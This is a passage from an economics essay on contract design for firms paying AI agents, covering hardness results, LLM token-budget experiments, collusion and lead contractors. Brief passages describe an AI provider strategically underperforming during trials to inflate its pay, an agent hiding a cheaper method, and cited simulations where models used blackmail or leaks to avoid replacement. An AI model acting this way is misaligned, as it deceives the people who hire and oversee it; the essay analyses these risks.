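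For subadditive functions, equal pay loses a larger factor in the worst case, on the order of √n. Feldman and colleagues proved that the loss can reach this order, and Ezra and colleagues proved the matching upper bound. The algorithm described in the previous section, which pays one agent or one group of about √n agents, already uses equal shares, so its guarantee also holds for equal pay.

Equal pay does not make the search easier outside the additive case. Feldman and colleagues prove this with the coverage problem from the section on single agents. In that problem, either some k parts cover a whole list of possible faults or the parts overlap heavily. Here each part belongs to a different agent, which can check any of the items in that part and needs a share of 1/(2k) to do so. If k agents can cover the whole list, the firm can pay each of them that share and keep half the job's value.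 If the parts overlap heavily, no contract leaves the firm more than 35% of the value. Therefore, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 70% of the best profit.

This f is a matroid rank function and therefore satisfies gross substitutes, one of the best-behaved classes. The difference between 0.50 and 0.35 is also a much larger share of the job's value than the amounts at stake in most of the earlier proofs. It supports the argument's third premise better than those proofs do, at least for large teams whose members each have many possible actions.

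For XOS functions with many actions per agent, Feldman and colleagues rule out every constant factor, with or without equal pay, because a demand query ignores which agent controls which action. Suppose four actions each add 0.25 to the probability of success and cost about 0.125. An agent that controls two of them will take both for a share of one half, which leaves the firm 0.25. If two different agents take one action each, both need a share of one half, and the firm keeps nothing. A demand query does not distinguish these cases, so it may return many agents doing one action each when the firm needs a few agents doing many. The proof uses this limitation to hide a small group of unusually productive agents. However, its lower bound on the factor is n^(1/7)/8, which exceeds 2 only with more than 268 million agents.

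### A service that chooses its own model

Sreenivas and Larson tested linear contracts on language models. Their service, which chooses a model and a token budget, receives a share α of the value of its accuracy. Each model produces no correct answers until it has used a certain number of tokens. After that, accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off:

accuracy = M × (1 − e^(−kx))

M is the model's maximum accuracy in per cent, k is how fast accuracy approaches M, and x is the number of tokens after the starting period. Each percentage point is worth 1 to the firm, and each token costs the service c.

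The service keeps adding tokens until another one would cost more than it brings in. Its accuracy is then M(1 − τ/α), where τ = c/(Mk) is the share at which the first token after the starting period just pays for itself. The firm keeps

(1 − α) × M × (1 − τ/α)

If the service had only one model, the firm's best share would be √τ. This is the same expression as Carroll's guarantee, with M as the known action's value and c/k as its cost. With two models, the firm must also find the critical value at which the service switches between them.

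To fit the curves, Sreenivas and Larson ran six small open-weight models on 2,962 mathematics problems and about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from many fields. They recorded the percentage each model answered correctly within each token budget. The fitted curves explained at least 98% of the variation for every model.

One pair consisted of the 1-billion-parameter and 3-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.2. On the mathematics problems their maximum accuracies were 50% and 82%, and the larger model cost four times as much per token. The calculated switching share was 0.367. The fitted curves give the following results:

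| Share paid (α) | Model used | Tokens per question | Accuracy | Firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.137 | 1B | 509 | 43% | 37 |
| Just under 0.367 | 1B | 695 | 47% | 30 |
| 0.367 | 3B | 592 | 70% | 45 |
| 0.409 | 3B | 615 | 72% | 42 |

While the service uses the smaller model, the firm does best by paying a share of 0.137, and it keeps about 37. At a share of 0.367, the service switches to the larger model and the firm keeps about 45. If the firm could specify the larger model, it would pay a share of only 0.227 and keep about 49, but a service free to choose runs the smaller model at that share.

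The stronger model is not always worth paying for. For two models distilled from DeepSeek R1, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, the switching share on the same problems was 0.731. By the same formula, the firm would keep about 21 at that share and 38 at the best share for the smaller model. In another pairing, the stronger model needed so many tokens that the calculated switching share was 1.33, above the maximum of 1, so no share would induce the service to use it. In a third, the model with the higher price per token reached good answers so much sooner that the service preferred it at every share.

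Sreenivas and Larson then tested whether the two sides could find these choices without knowing the curves. They used bandit algorithms, which try different options and gradually favour those that have worked best. They ran the service's algorithm on 2,000 random shares, with 16 questions each time, and it chose one of two models and one of 21 token budgets. The shares at which it learned to switch were typically within 10% to 15% of the calculated ones.

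For the Llama pair, the service learned to switch at 0.409 instead of the calculated 0.367. A firm that trusted the calculation and offered 0.367 would get the smaller model and keep about 30. If it offered 0.409 to a service that would switch at 0.367, it would lose only about 2.

The firm's algorithm chose among 21 shares for 3,000 rounds while the trained service stayed fixed, and it settled close to the calculated best share. That took 48,000 questions, so a firm would need a large volume of similar work to learn this way. Sreenivas and Larson ran each experiment with only one random seed and did not test a firm and a service that learn at the same time. They also gave the service's algorithm a formula based on their theory, and a version without it took longer to learn.

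Three larger language models did less well when Sreenivas and Larson had them make the service's choices. They gave each model the prices, the goal of maximising profit and the results of its last 20 decisions. All three chose the stronger Llama model more often as the share rose towards the switching point and beyond. But two chose it too often at low shares, and all three bought fewer tokens than the most profitable amount.

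None of these problems is computationally hard. The service picks one model and one budget, and each additional model adds at most one switching share for the firm to check. In one of Sreenivas and Larson's examples, a third model is not worth using at any share, even though it is better than the cheapest one. The firm's problem could become hard if the service chose a model separately for each of many subtasks whose results depended on one another.

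## What more computing power changes

The fourth premise of the argument from hardness is that neither more computing power nor an AI model searching for the contract would help a firm with a hard contract problem. That depends on whether the firm lacks computing power, because it knows f but cannot search all the possible sets, or lacks information, because it doesn't know f. A faster computer would not supply the missing information.

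### Searching every set

NP-hardness describes how running time grows with the size of the job, so it doesn't rule out solving small jobs exactly. Suppose a firm knows f and has 20 possible agents, who can form 2^20 sets, or about a million. For each set, the firm calculates the shares the members need and what it would keep. This takes around twenty million simple steps, which a laptop completes almost instantly. With one agent and 20 actions, the firm can compare the agent's payoff lines for all the sets of actions and find every critical value. Either search gives the exact best contract, whatever class f belongs to.

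The table assumes that one computer checks a million sets a second.

| Agents or actions | Sets | One computer | A million computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 1 second | Instant |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 18 minutes | Instant |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 13 days | 1 second |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 36 years | 19 minutes |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 37,000 years | 13 days |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^16 years | 40 billion years |

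Multiplying computing power by a million lets a firm search exhaustively over only about twenty more agents or actions. The fourth premise is therefore false for a job with twenty or thirty parts if the firm knows f, but it is true of exhaustive search for a job with a hundred parts.

Only parts that differ from one another count towards these totals. With a hundred identical copies of one model, the firm chooses only the size of the team, so it compares a hundred options. With twenty copies of each of five models, it compares about four million. But agents with several actions each reach the limit quickly. Five agents with six actions each have about a billion combinations.

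### Whether P equals NP

For larger jobs, the theorems that assume P ≠ NP apply to any machine with only polynomial time, including one that runs an AI model. An AI model might find a better algorithm than any people have found, but if P ≠ NP, it cannot find one that is fast on every input.

As of early December 2026, nobody has published a proof either way. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) describes the nearest result, VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI each proved on 23 November. It means that circuits that can only add and multiply need more than polynomially many steps to compute the permanent, a certain sum of products of a matrix's entries.

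Ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply, and may be much more powerful. Fortnow illustrates how different the two settings are in his post on Computational Complexity. It is NP-hard to decide whether any input makes a simple two-layer logical circuit output "true". The corresponding question for circuits that add and multiply is whether the circuit computes anything other than zero, and a fast randomized algorithm can answer it.

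Fortnow concludes that P versus NP remains far out of reach for people and machines. Aaronson is more optimistic. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, quote him as feeling for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far away. He puts his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%. It fell from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, then VP ≠ VNP raised it by a point.

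The contract theorems do not rely on the exponential-time hypothesis, so they still hold after its refutation by OpenAI and, a day later, by Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

If P equaled NP, the conditional theorems would no longer show that anything is hard. A firm with a short formula for f could find the exact best contract in polynomial time, for one agent or for a team whose members work or shirk. But polynomial time can still be too slow to be useful, and Basu and Sabin point out that a proof of P = NP would not necessarily provide a practical shortcut.

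### The cost of measuring f

To search a million sets exhaustively, a firm must first obtain the value of f for each one. The lower bounds on queries apply to gathering this information, and they hold even for a firm with unlimited computing power. With thirty actions, the construction that Dütting and colleagues use in *The Query Complexity of Contracts* would require on the order of a million demand queries. A firm can avoid this only by knowing something about the structure of f. For example, if it knows that f is additive, it needs only thirty success probabilities.

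The query model also leaves out a large practical cost. A value query returns an exact probability, while a firm that tries out a set of agents sees only successes and failures. To estimate a probability p to within a margin m with 95% confidence, it needs about this many runs:

1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

The number of runs needed is highest when p is 0.5, where a margin of error of 0.05 takes 385 runs. Ten agents form 1,024 sets, so testing all of them takes about 394,000 runs. If each run lasts ten minutes and the firm does one at a time, the tests take seven and a half years. A computer can then find the best team from the results in a fraction of a second.

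Even after these runs, around fifty of the estimates could miss by more than 0.05. To be 95% confident that every estimate is within 0.05 of the true value, the firm needs about 1,650 runs per set, or 1.7 million in total.

Shares are even harder to estimate, because they depend on differences between two probabilities. In the earlier example of redundant attempts, the third agent adds 0.125 to the probability of success and needs a share of 0.32. If the firm does 385 runs with that agent and 385 without it, its estimate of the contribution could easily fall between 0.07 and 0.18. The share it calculates would be between 0.22 and 0.57.

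For a team of ten, the exponential number of sets therefore seriously hinders measurement but not calculation. Knowing the structure of f reduces the number of runs needed. For example, if the ten agents are identical, only the size of the team matters, and 3,850 runs give the same precision as 394,000.

### Simulators and learned models

A firm could do most of its test runs in a simulator. Each run would then use computing time instead of a real job, so more computing power would help. But the results are useful only if the simulator models f accurately.

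Some simulators are built on an understanding of the job. If the firm knows that a repair has three stages and all three must succeed, it has a short description of f, and only computational hardness remains. A model trained on past results, by contrast, relies only on those results and the assumption that similar sets have similar chances of success. That assumption fails in the query proofs, where a learned model would predict that the special set does no better than its neighbours.

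Small errors in a model can also cause large losses near a critical value. In Sreenivas and Larson's experiment, a firm that relied on the fitted curves for the Llama pair would have offered slightly too little and got the smaller model.

Even a firm with a perfect model of the job may fail to predict what the agent will do, because the agent acts on its own beliefs about what works. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies a principal and an agent with different models of how actions lead to results. The principal must infer the agent's model to design a suitable contract. In the original three-action example, running the tests adds 0.2 to the probability of success and costs 0.1, so the agent runs them if its share is 0.5. If the agent believes that the tests add only 0.15, it runs them only if its share is at least 0.67. A firm that offers 0.5 then keeps 0.15 instead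 of 0.25, even though it was right about f.

### The agent as an oracle

With a single agent, a firm may not need to test sets of actions. Finding the agent's best response to a share amounts to answering a demand query, which is NP-hard when f is submodular, but the agent has to find that response anyway. The firm can post a share, let the agent work and count the successes. A sufficiently capable agent therefore answers the demand queries for the firm, and the single-agent FPTAS requires only those answers.

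Dütting and colleagues prove in *Combinatorial Contracts* that, for each share it tries, the algorithm needs only the probability of success when the agent responds optimally. They take these probabilities as given. One can infer from the theorems, though they do not state it, that the firm does not need to know which actions the agent took or what they cost.

If the inference is right, it weakens the single-agent result that rules out any constant-factor approximation for submodular f, because the proof of that result relies on agents solving an NP-hard problem. Either real agents can solve it, and the firm can observe their answers, or they can't, and so don't behave as the theorem assumes.

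If the firm tries the twenty multiples of 0.05 below 1, with 385 jobs at each, it needs 7,700 jobs, however many actions the agent has. Testing every set of just ten actions would take 394,000. In the three-action example, 385 jobs at each of the three critical values would identify 0.5 as the best of them about 99% of the time.

Dütting and colleagues show how the firm can also find the next critical value by repeatedly halving an interval and checking whether the agent's success rate has changed. In the three-action example, suppose the firm knows that the agent succeeds 30% of the time at a share of 0.35 and 50% of the time at 0.65. With five rounds of 200 jobs each, the firm can then find, to within 0.01, the share at which the agent switches actions, again with about 99% reliability.

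The saving is largest for the job with a special set of fifteen actions, where the firm would otherwise have to test tens of millions of sets. At a share slightly above 3/4, the agent succeeds almost every time if the special set exists and 14 times in 15 if it does not. After 44 successes in a row, the firm can be fairly sure that the set exists.

The method would need about 104,000 jobs to test the 271 shares that the full FPTAS tried in the earlier calculation, at 385 jobs per share. It would need even more if success is rare, because its guarantee is a percentage of the best profit. The method also does not extend to choosing a team. The algorithms for teams use demand queries with artificial prices. The answer to each query is a set of agents, and observing a single agent's behaviour does not reveal that set.

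### Agents that expect to be studied

An agent may answer dishonestly if it knows that the firm will use the answers to set the agent's pay. The usual theory of learning contracts avoids this problem by assumption. In *Single-dimensional Contract Design* (2025), for example, a new agent arrives in each round, chooses its best response to the contract on offer and leaves. Such an agent gains nothing by misleading the firm, but an AI provider that handles thousands of jobs for the same client might.

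Suppose the agent in the three-action example knows that the firm is trying twenty shares with 385 jobs at each. It does nothing at shares below 0.95 and takes all three actions at 0.95. The firm sees every job fail at the lower shares and every job succeed at 0.95, so it settles on 0.95 and keeps 0.05 per job. The agent's costs are 0.60, so it earns 0.35 per job, compared with 0.05 at the share the firm would otherwise have chosen. By staying idle during the trial, the agent gives up pay worth about 570 times the full value of one job. It recovers this after roughly 1,900 further jobs and comes out ahead from then on.

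*Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (Deng and Li, 2026) analyses this kind of manipulation in general. The agent first decides which actions to reveal through its behaviour, and the firm then designs the best contract for those actions without suspecting that there are others. One example is a software developer who hides an efficient workflow while the parties agree on a project's scope.

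If the firm cannot verify costs, the agent can take the entire surplus by revealing only the most valuable action and behaving as if that action cost as much as it produces. If the firm can verify costs, the agent must incur any cost it pretends to have. It may still waste effort deliberately, and it can always secure at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the maximum surplus. The firm's profit can be an arbitrarily small fraction of that surplus. But if the most productive action is worth at most L times as much as the least productive one that achieves anything, the firm keeps at least a fraction on the order of 1/log L.

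An AI provider that reports audited token counts is closer to the second case than one that reveals nothing. Competition should also help, because a provider that refuses to work at 0.5 may lose the job to a rival. The firm in Deng and Li's model is particularly easy to exploit because it deals with only one agent and never suspects it.

An agent can mislead a firm without intending to if it is still learning. Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, study agents that favour whichever action would have earned the most over all past jobs. Their example has three options:

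- Idling costs nothing and always fails.
- Moderate effort costs 1/6 and succeeds half the time.
- Full effort costs 1/2 and always succeeds.

An agent that responds optimally switches to moderate effort at a share of 1/3 and to full effort at 2/3. The firm keeps 1/3 per job at either share, and no fixed share earns it more. But it can exploit a learning agent by offering slightly more than 2/3 for the first half of the jobs and nothing for the second half. Over the second half, the agent drops to moderate effort and keeps working unpaid, because moderate effort still has a better record than idling. The firm keeps an average of 5/12 per job, a quarter more than with the best fixed share.

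The same habit would distort a trial. Suppose the firm offers the agent a share of 0.7 for a hundred jobs and then 0.3 for another hundred. A share of 0.3 is too low to make effort worthwhile, but the agent keeps working because its average share over all the jobs is still at least 0.5. The firm records a success rate of about 55% at a share of 0.3 and concludes that it can keep 0.38 per job. If the firm then fixes the share at 0.3, the agent stops working about a thousand jobs later.

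More sophisticated learners avoid this trap by also checking, for each action they have taken, whether a different one would have done better on those same jobs. Guruganesh and colleagues note that changing the contract over time earns the firm no more from such an agent than the best fixed contract does. Even against simpler learners, the firm's advantage shrinks when it does not know how many jobs there will be.

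With AI agents, a firm may be able to start each trial with a fresh copy that has no memory of earlier shares. That prevents the accidental distortion, but a provider that keeps its own records could still distort the trials deliberately.

Feldman also mentions that when agents differ in ways the firm cannot see, the number of critical values determines how much data the firm needs to learn a good contract.

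### Agents that make mistakes

Weaker agents create a different problem, because the best contract leaves no room for error. At a share of 0.5 in the three-action example, the agent is exactly indifferent between running the tests and skipping them. If a tiny error leads it to skip them, the firm keeps 0.15 instead of 0.25. At a share of 0.52, running the tests earns the agent an extra 0.004 and the firm keeps 0.24, so the firm gives up 0.01 to protect itself against losing 0.10.

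A less careful agent needs a larger margin. If the agent may overlook gains of up to 0.02, the firm has to offer 0.60 to be sure the agent runs the tests, which leaves the firm with 0.20. The firm would keep less if it allowed the same margin at either of the other two critical values.

*Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) shows that a principal can efficiently compute the best contract for an agent that may take any nearly optimal action. This differs from Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. The result applies to the classic problem, in which the agent picks one action from a list. If the agent could combine any of thirty actions, the list would need an entry for each combination, or about a billion entries.

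An agent's tolerance for small losses can also benefit the firm. In *The Complexity of Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for jobs with a fixed number of actions but too many results to list. It uses this tolerance to earn the firm at least as much as the best ordinary contract would.

Mistakes also matter when the agent is used as an oracle. The FPTAS relies on a higher share never making success less likely, which holds for best responses but not for every reasonable way of choosing actions. Suppose a thorough method finds a fault with probability 0.7 and costs 0.2, while each of two quick methods independently finds it with probability 0.5 and costs 0.1. An agent searches greedily, adding whichever method brings the largest net gain.

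| Share paid | Greedy agent's choice | Probability of success | Firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Both quick methods | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| 0.55 | Thorough method only | 0.70 | 0.315 |

At a share of 0.55, the thorough method looks best as a first step, and neither quick method is then worth adding, even though the agent would have earned more with the two quick ones. Paying the agent more has made the job less likely to succeed, so a firm that tries only a few shares can no longer assume that rounding up is safe. But a greedy agent is easier to predict than a perfect one, because a firm that knows f, the costs and how the agent searches can run the same search itself in polynomial time.

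### Actions the firm did not foresee

A very capable agent may find actions that are not on the firm's list, and an exhaustive search then finds the best contract only for the listed actions. In the three-action example, a share of 0.5 leaves the agent only 0.05. Suppose the agent finds a free shortcut that succeeds 12% of the time and does not combine with the other actions. The shortcut earns it 0.06, so it switches, and the firm's profit falls from 0.25 to 0.06. Carroll's guarantee implies that a share of 0.5 leaves the firm at least 0.05 here whatever actions the agent finds, provided that the successes are real.

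New actions can also benefit both sides. If the agent instead finds a method that costs 0.1 and succeeds 90% of the time, it earns 0.35 and the firm keeps 0.45. But if the firm knew about the method, it could offer a share of about 0.11 and keep 0.80. The agent therefore has a strong reason to hide its discovery, just as Deng and Li's software developer does.

Posting shares and counting successes has an advantage over calculation here, because the success rates reflect whatever actions the agent takes, including any the firm hasn't thought of. But the rates describe the agent only as it was during the trial. If the provider switches to a new model, the firm may have to repeat all 7,700 jobs.

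## Whether a group of AI agents counts as one agent or several

A firm can learn how a single agent will respond by posting shares and counting successes, but this does not help it choose a team. Several hardness theorems also give very different results for one agent and for many. A firm that hires a group of AI agents therefore needs to know whether the group counts as one agent or several. The number of models running does not settle this, because a company that puts a hundred copies of a model on one job may still be a single agent.

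In Ezra and colleagues' model, agent i's payoff is α_i f(S) − c(S_i), where S is the set of all agents' actions and S_i is the set of agent i's own actions. Whoever collects the share α_i and bears the cost c(S_i) counts as one agent, no matter how many AI models do the work.

### Payment, costs and coordination

This definition leads to three practical questions: who gets paid for success, who bears the compute bill, and who can coordinate the work?

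| Arrangement | Who gets paid | Who bears the compute bill | Who can coordinate | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of a model run by one company | The company | The company | The company | One agent with many actions |
| Services from rival companies | Each company | Each company | Nobody, unless they collude | A team |
| Lead contractor that can check its subcontractors' work | The lead | Subcontractors, whose costs the lead covers | The lead | Roughly one agent |
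| Lead contractor that cannot check it | The lead, which promises part to the others | Subcontractors | Nobody fully | One agent to the firm, a team to the lead |

Two rival coding tools that rent the same model from the same laboratory still count as two agents, because each collects its own payment and saves only its own money by doing less. They tend to fail on the same faults, which affects f but not the number of agents. If the client pays the compute bill directly, a service saves nothing by running a cheaper model, so it no longer has this reason to cut corners.

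*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) uses a different test. It counts a supervisor model and its sub-agents as principal and agents if the sub-agents have private information and have goals that conflict with the supervisor's. Neither condition depends on ownership, so copies run by one company could count as several agents.

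The condition about private information is easy to meet. Sub-agents read documents and tool results that the supervisor never sees, and a supervisor that checked everything would gain little by delegating. The evidence for conflicting goals is weaker. Rauba and colleagues cite simulations in which models sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked information when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. The conflict in those simulations was between models and people, and Rauba and colleagues describe their extension to models that supervise other models as forward-looking. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but expect this to change as agents act for different users and organisations.

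Even a sub-agent with its own goal would not count as an extra agent in the contract theorems, because it receives no share and pays no compute bill. Rauba and colleagues call the notion of a contract ill-defined here. The outside firm would still be dealing with one company, though one with imperfect control over its own actions. The sub-agents would count as separate agents if the company gave each one a separate reward that it worked to increase, such as computing credits it could keep, and the company would then have its own team problem.

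### One share for two actions

Suppose there are two ways to repair the payment page. Each works with probability 0.6 on its own, the two together work with probability 0.9, and each costs 0.09.

| Owners | Methods used | Share | Firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | One | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Separate | Both | 0.30 to each | 0.36 |
| One company | One | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| One company | Both | 0.30 in total | 0.63 |

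If one method is already in use, adding the other raises the probability of success by only 0.3, so its owner needs a share of 0.09/0.3 = 0.3. If the methods have separate owners, the firm must pay each of them 0.3 to get both, and it does better to hire just one. A company that owns both methods needs 0.3 only once, because the same share rewards every action that makes success more likely. At that share it earns 0.27 − 0.18 = 0.09 with both methods and 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09 with one, so by the usual tie-breaking convention it uses both.

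The difference grows with the number of overlapping attempts. In the earlier example of redundant attempts, the firm kept 0.035 after hiring a third separate agent. If a single company made the same three attempts, it would need a share of only 0.32, and the firm would keep 0.595.

Common ownership can also hurt the firm, because a company that owns several agents can swap one's action for another's. Suppose a thorough method works with probability 0.9 and costs 0.18, a quick one works with probability 0.6 and costs 0.03, and using both works no more often than the thorough one alone. If the methods have separate owners, the firm pays the thorough service a share of 0.2 and keeps 0.72. A company that owns both would use the quick method at that share. It would switch to the thorough one only at a share of 0.5, which would leave the firm 0.45, so the firm does best to pay a share of 0.05 for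 the quick method and keep 0.57. Sreenivas and Larson's service poses the same problem, because it ran the smaller Llama model at shares that would have covered the cost of the larger one.

### How ownership changes the computation

The same n actions, with the same f and the same costs, can present a delegating firm with either of the two basic problems. If one company owns all the actions, the firm faces the single-agent problem. If n companies own one each, it faces the problem of a team whose members work or shirk. Any difference between the theorems for the two cases is therefore due to ownership.

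| Class of f | One owner | A separate owner for each action |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Exact | FPTAS, but the exact optimum is NP-hard |
| Gross substitutes | Exact | Constant factor, but no PTAS unless P = NP |
| Ultra | Exact | No factor less than exponential in n |
| Supermodular | Exact | No constant factor, unless P = NP |
| Submodular, value queries only | No constant factor, unless P = NP | Constant factor |
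| Submodular, value and demand queries | FPTAS | Constant factor, but no PTAS |

With one owner, the firm no longer has to choose a team. This makes the problem easier in every row except the one for submodular f with value queries only, where a single owner's choice of actions may be too hard to predict. If the firm can learn that choice by posting shares, the problem is easier in that row too.

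Many groups of AI agents fall between these extremes because a few companies each run many copies. With complements, adding a second owner already rules out any finite guarantee, unless P = NP. However, Ezra and colleagues also give an exact algorithm that is fast whenever there are few critical contracts.

For submodular f, Feldman describes an algorithm that uses value and demand queries and guarantees a constant fraction of the best profit, whichever equilibrium the companies settle on. It relies on what she calls the doubling lemma. Suppose no company would gain by dropping part of its work under some set of shares. If the firm doubles all the shares and adds a tiny amount to each, every equilibrium under the new shares is at least half as productive as the original plan.

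This guarantee no longer holds when total pay is capped and several owners each have several actions. Feldman reports that in this case no fast algorithm can guarantee any finite approximation factor for submodular f, even with demand queries. With the same kind of cap, a constant factor is possible if each owner has only one action, and an FPTAS exists if there is only one owner. The contract problem can therefore be harder when several owners have several actions each than in either of these simpler cases.

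### Side contracts between rivals

Rival services can behave like one company without merging if they sign a side contract, a private agreement about who does which work and how to divide the pay. Itoh (1990) proved in *Coalitions, incentives, and risk sharing* that agreements to share risk never benefit the principal when the agents cannot observe one another's effort, but that side contracts can lower the cost of getting the work done when they can observe it perfectly. If the agents share a single job, the second result holds only when they are sufficiently alike.

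In the example with two repair methods, suppose the firm promises each of two rival owners a share of 0.15. If they act independently, one works and the other free rides, so the firm keeps 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If they can observe each other's work and enforce a side contract, they jointly hold a share of 0.3 and face the same choice as a single owner. Both then work, and the firm keeps 0.63, so collusion helps the firm in this case.

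Baliga and Sjöström (1998), in *Decentralization and Collusion*, study an intermediate case, in which only one agent can see the other's work. In their example, a builder can judge an architect's blueprint, but the architect cannot watch the construction. Similarly, a service that deploys code might be able to check the quality of code from another service, which cannot watch the deployment.

With the numbers from the repair example, the formula gives a share of 0.4 to the service that can check, which pays 0.1 of it to the other service if the job succeeds. The other service's expected payment is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which just covers its cost. The checking service needs the remaining 0.3 to do its own work.

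| What two separate owners can see | Total share for both to work | Firm keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the other's work | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| One sees the other's work | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Each sees the other's work | 0.30 | 0.63 |

The total in the middle row is 0.4 rather than 0.3 because Baliga and Sjöström assume that neither agent has any money before the firm pays. The checking service can pay its partner only after a success, so it keeps the fee if the project fails, which weakens its reason to work. If it could pay the 0.09 in advance, a share of 0.3 would be enough. A lead contractor is therefore closer to a single owner if it pays its subcontractors' compute bills regardless of the result than if it pays them only out of its reward.

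Side contracts can also hurt the firm. In the example with a thorough and a quick method, suppose the firm pays the thorough service a share of 0.2. That service could secretly pay its rival 0.03 to do the job with the quick method. The thorough service would then earn 0.09 instead of nothing, and the firm would keep 0.48 instead of 0.72.

Collusion does further harm when the firm can measure each agent's results separately, because it stops the firm from comparing the agents to remove the effect of shared luck. Holmström and Milgrom (1990), in *Regulating trade among agents*, compared this advantage with the benefits of cooperation. As Itoh (1991) recounts in *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations*, they found that side contracts between agents who can monitor each other help the principal only if the correlation between their results is below a certain level. The results of services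 built on similar models may well be correlated above that level, in which case the firm would do better to prevent side contracts between them.

Partial cooperation may not be a good compromise either. *Incentives to Help in Multi-agent Situations* (Itoh, 1991) shows that a principal wants either strict specialisation or substantial teamwork.

A principal could try to stop collusion by making agents' promises of bribes unreliable. In one scheme that Baliga and Sjöström analyse, the principal pays secret, random wages that are sometimes zero. An agent can then always claim to have received nothing, so nobody will rely on its promise to share. They note that a court might struggle to enforce such wages.

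### Hiring a lead contractor

A firm can promise a share A to a lead contractor and let it hire the other services, instead of paying every service itself. Tomašev and colleagues write that an AI agent with a task can do it alone, pass it to a sub-agent whose abilities it fully knows, use an outside agent it already trusts, or try a new one. With each later option, the lead generally knows less about the work it is paying for.

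A lead that cannot observe effort has to motivate its subcontractors with shares of its own reward. If it hires the set S, it keeps

(A − sum of the shares α_i) × f(S)

where each α_i is again the agent's cost divided by its marginal contribution. This is the firm's own team problem with A in place of 1. Dividing by A turns it back into the original problem with every cost multiplied by 1/A, so the lead's problem belongs to the same family and the hardness theorems apply to it too. The lead may know its subcontractors better than the firm does, but subcontracting alone does not make the search easier.

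The firm must also leave the lead a profit. In the earlier three-stage pipeline, the firm keeps 0.39 if it pays three separate agents. A lead that cannot see their work must promise them shares totalling 0.46. If the lead's own share were only slightly above 0.46, it would earn more by paying nobody and collecting its reward in the 12.5% of cases where careless work succeeds. The lead hires all three only if its share is at least 0.56, which leaves the firm 0.32. If a single company carried out all three stages, the firm would keep 0.55.

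*Delegated Contracting* (2025) analyses how much is lost when a principal uses an intermediary instead of designing all the contracts centrally. The principal can limit which menus of contracts the intermediary may offer, and has to balance its own authority against the intermediary's flexibility. *Contracting with a Mechanism Designer* (2025) studies a crowdsourcing market in which the principal shares profits with an intermediary that selects an agent for the task. If the candidates differ only in their costs, the best contract with the intermediary is linear, even for tasks with many possible results. This supports paying a lead agent a simple share of the profits, but the intermediary selects only one agent, so the model leaves out the difficulty of choosing a team.

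Baliga and Sjöström find that the lead should usually be the agent who can inspect the other's work, such as a builder who sees the architect's blueprint. The main exception is when the architect's effort is relatively costly and makes the builder's effort more productive. A builder in charge would then save money by accepting a poor blueprint, while an architect in charge would have a reason to produce a good one, because a good blueprint lowers the pay the builder needs to work hard.

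### Correlated failures and market power

The repair example favours a single contractor partly because the two methods seldom fail together. If they failed independently, the probability that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, not 0.9. The contractor would need a share of 0.375 to use both, and the firm would keep 0.525, barely more than the 0.51 it gets from one method. If the probability that at least one worked fell below about 0.83, the firm would do better to pay for only one method. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that copies of the same model tend to fail on the same questions, so a contractor that merely runs more copies may offer little advantage.

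Two separately owned, rival services with different models may fail together less often than one contractor's agents, but the firm has to pay both. With the same costs, hiring both beats hiring one only if the probability that both succeed is at least 0.98. A single contractor could instead run models from different developers, and a large enough share would give it a reason to do so, unless the more varied models cost too much.

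The comparison also assumes that the firm sets the share. If only one contractor owns both methods and can set the share itself, it could demand 0.43. The firm would then keep 0.51, the same as from a service with one method, and the contractor would get the entire gain from common ownership. If the other services went out of business, the contractor could demand almost the whole value.

A firm can limit this power by having several companies, each able to use both methods, compete for the whole job. But it should not automatically accept the lowest bid. At a share of 0.29, the winner would use only one method, and the firm would keep 0.43 instead of the 0.63 it could keep at a share of 0.30.

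## Whether AI agents respond to payment as the theory assumes

The examples so far assume that an agent works exactly when its share covers the cost. With AI agents, "payment" can mean money for the company that runs the agent, reward that shapes a model during training, or a payoff described in a prompt. The assumption is much more likely to hold for money than for a described payoff.

### Money, training reward and stated payoffs

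A company that earns money from successful jobs also pays for the computing behind them. It can test which model and token budget earn it the most and use those. The company can therefore give its best response to the contract even if the model doesn't care about money or know the contract exists. The main doubt is that a provider with thousands of clients may choose one default setting for all of them, so a client that raises the share it pays from 0.3 to 0.5 would see no change in the work.

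Reinforcement learning adjusts a program towards actions that earned more reward, so a payment that counts as reward should push the program towards a best response. Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) built an early system that uses payments this way in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. At each step of a game, the principal offers payments for the possible results, and the agent's reward is its own payoff plus any payment it receives.

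In one example from Ivanov and colleagues, a free action produces the result the principal wants 10% of the time, and an action that costs the agent 0.8 produces it 90% of the time. The result is worth about 1.56 to the principal. A payment of 1 for the result leaves the agent indifferent between the two actions. The principal keeps 0.50 on average if the agent takes the costly action, but only 0.06 if a small learning error leads the agent to choose the free one. Ivanov and colleagues therefore allow for small extra payments, which they call nudging. A payment of 1.05 would leave the principal 0.455 on average and give the agent a clear reason to take the costly action.

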